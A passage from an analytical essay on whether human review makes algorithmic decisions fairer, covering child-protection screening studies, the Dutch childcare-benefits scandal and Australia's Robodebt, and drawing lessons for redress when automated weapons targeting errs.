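Staff with the tool produced less than half the gap the tool would have produced alone, but their decisions were hardly more equal than before they had it. The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool was more accurate than the staff (51.0 per cent against 46.5), but in the corrected one the staff were more accurate (50.4 per cent against 48.4). The researchers now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate.

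Staff told the researchers that the tool gave high scores to families with a long history of using public services, even if the new allegation was minor, and that they adjusted for this. Black families in the county tended to have more such history, so the adjustment would narrow the racial gap even if staff didn't think about race.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the tool also reduced racial disparities in the staff's decisions. They object that the comparison with the tool alone is theoretical, because its designers never meant it to work without people. They instead compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using records from 2010 to 2020. Reports involving black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced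 this gap by 3.3 points. It also roughly halved the gap in how often children were removed from their homes within three months. Most of the change came from high-risk cases, where investigation was often the default. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, so an independent replication would be welcome.

These findings are compatible, because staff can reduce the tool's disparities while the tool makes staff more consistent with one another. Rittenhouse and colleagues found less variation between workers after the tool was introduced.

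The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial that Grimon and Mills ran in another American county, with 4,681 participants (*Better Together?*, 2025). Teams of about five social workers could consult a similar score for some families but not for others. With the score, hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21 per cent, although the teams investigated no more families overall. They investigated fewer black children with low scores, with no detectable increase in harm. Gaps in harm between groups also seemed to narrow, but these estimates were not statistically significant, and only 4 per cent of the children were black. For legal and practical reasons, the algorithm did not decide alone for any family. In the paper's February 2026 version, Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better on both child safety and fairness than the algorithm would have done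 alone.

### Why the results differ

The child-protection workers had independent information. They knew what the caller had said, and in Allegheny they could look up the correct records when the tool had used wrong ones. Green and Chen's participants and the European professionals saw little or nothing that the software had not already used. When such reviewers depart from the software's advice, they are more likely to be guessing or acting on prejudice.

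But extra information can allow prejudice to affect decisions. Kentucky's judges had information that the checklist left out, and the racial gap may still have widened. Letting others question a decision probably helps. In Allegheny a supervisor reviewed each recommendation, and Grimon and Mills found that the score improved fairness more in larger teams.

Experience may also affect how well staff spot the tool's errors. Allegheny's staff had learned to screen calls before the tool gave them scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would be as good at spotting errors. The tool has now been in use for ten years, so many current staff have probably never worked without it.

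The studies also measure different effects. Stapleton and colleagues compared people using a tool with the tool alone, which is the comparison needed to learn whether human review makes a system fairer. Albright compared people using a tool with people working without one, as did Rittenhouse and colleagues. That comparison can show whether a tool makes people's decisions fairer, but not whether human review improves the fairness of the tool.

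All these tools were simple by the standards of 2026. They produced a score or a grade, and none could produce a fluent written argument for its recommendation. Reviewers may find it harder to reject a recommendation when an AI system supplies such an argument, but these studies did not test that.

### What redress took in two benefits scandals

Gaudeul and colleagues mention the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal as a case where automated selection led to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back their entire childcare allowance, sometimes over small paperwork mistakes. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, software scored applications for risk, and Amnesty International found in 2021 that not having Dutch nationality raised the score. An official then checked the high-scoring applications but received no explanation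 of why the software had selected them.

Parents could appeal, but this seldom helped. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted that a minor error could cost a family the whole allowance. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families and recommended compensation, but he could not order it. Journalists and members of parliament kept pursuing the case. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month.

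The state then offered at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognised as a victim. Parents had to apply, and officials had to assess every claim. In 2025, eight years after the ombudsman's report, many parents were still waiting for a decision on losses above 30,000 euros.

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong partly because the government removed a human check. Officials used to investigate when a welfare recipient's reported earnings did not match tax records. Under Robodebt, which began with a pilot in 2015, software spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any difference as a likely debt, which the recipient had to disprove. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits. The software would calculate her income as 1,000 dollars a fortnight, even while she was unemployed.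 Its errors therefore fell on people with irregular work rather than those with steady earnings, although it did not use race or nationality.

From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, but kept using the method on everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme that year but did not settle whether it was lawful. A test case in the Federal Court finally led the government to concede, in November 2019, that such a debt was invalid.

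According to the court's later count, the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money without requiring people to apply. A class action added 112 million dollars, which would average less than 300 dollars for each person who had paid. A royal commission reported in 2023 on what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million.

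Individual appeals achieved little in either country, because the fault lay in a rule that applied to everyone. Large-scale redress began only when a court or parliament dealt with the scheme as a whole. This supports the case for institutional oversight, although the redress came years late. The evidence on oversight by operators is mixed. An Australian official who looked at a payslip could have caught many of the errors, but Dutch officials did check applications and still pursued innocent parents.

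### What carries over to weapons

Two mothers told Australia's royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt demands. A refund could not help the sons, just as no payment can help someone killed by a weapon. The United States has made condolence payments to some families of civilians its forces killed, but these payments are voluntary and are not an admission of legal liability.

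None of the studies above tested weapons, and there seems to be no public evidence on whether human review makes targeting errors fall more equally across groups. These errors could easily fall unequally. The road-clearing aircraft's software might mistake shepherds for fighters more often in one valley than in another because the shepherds there carry a kind of stick that was missing from its training images. An operator from abroad may not recognise the stick either, so she would correct fewer errors in the valley where the software makes more of them.

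Israeli officers' disputed account of Lavender, the system that proposed people as targets in Gaza, suggests that human review corrected the system's mistakes unequally. If officers mainly checked that a target was male, they would have removed women the system had marked by mistake but left nearly all the wrongly marked men.

An army could measure such differences in a simulator by showing operators equal numbers of harmless people from each group and recording how many strikes on each group they stop. In a war, families in remote places are less likely to report a death, so the worst-affected group could appear to be the safest in the official figures.

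Automatic refunds are the part of the response to Robodebt most worth copying. If a review found that a strike had killed a shepherd because of a faulty target profile, the army could ground the aircraft, search its records for every other strike that used the same profile, and look for the victims' families without waiting for them to file a claim.
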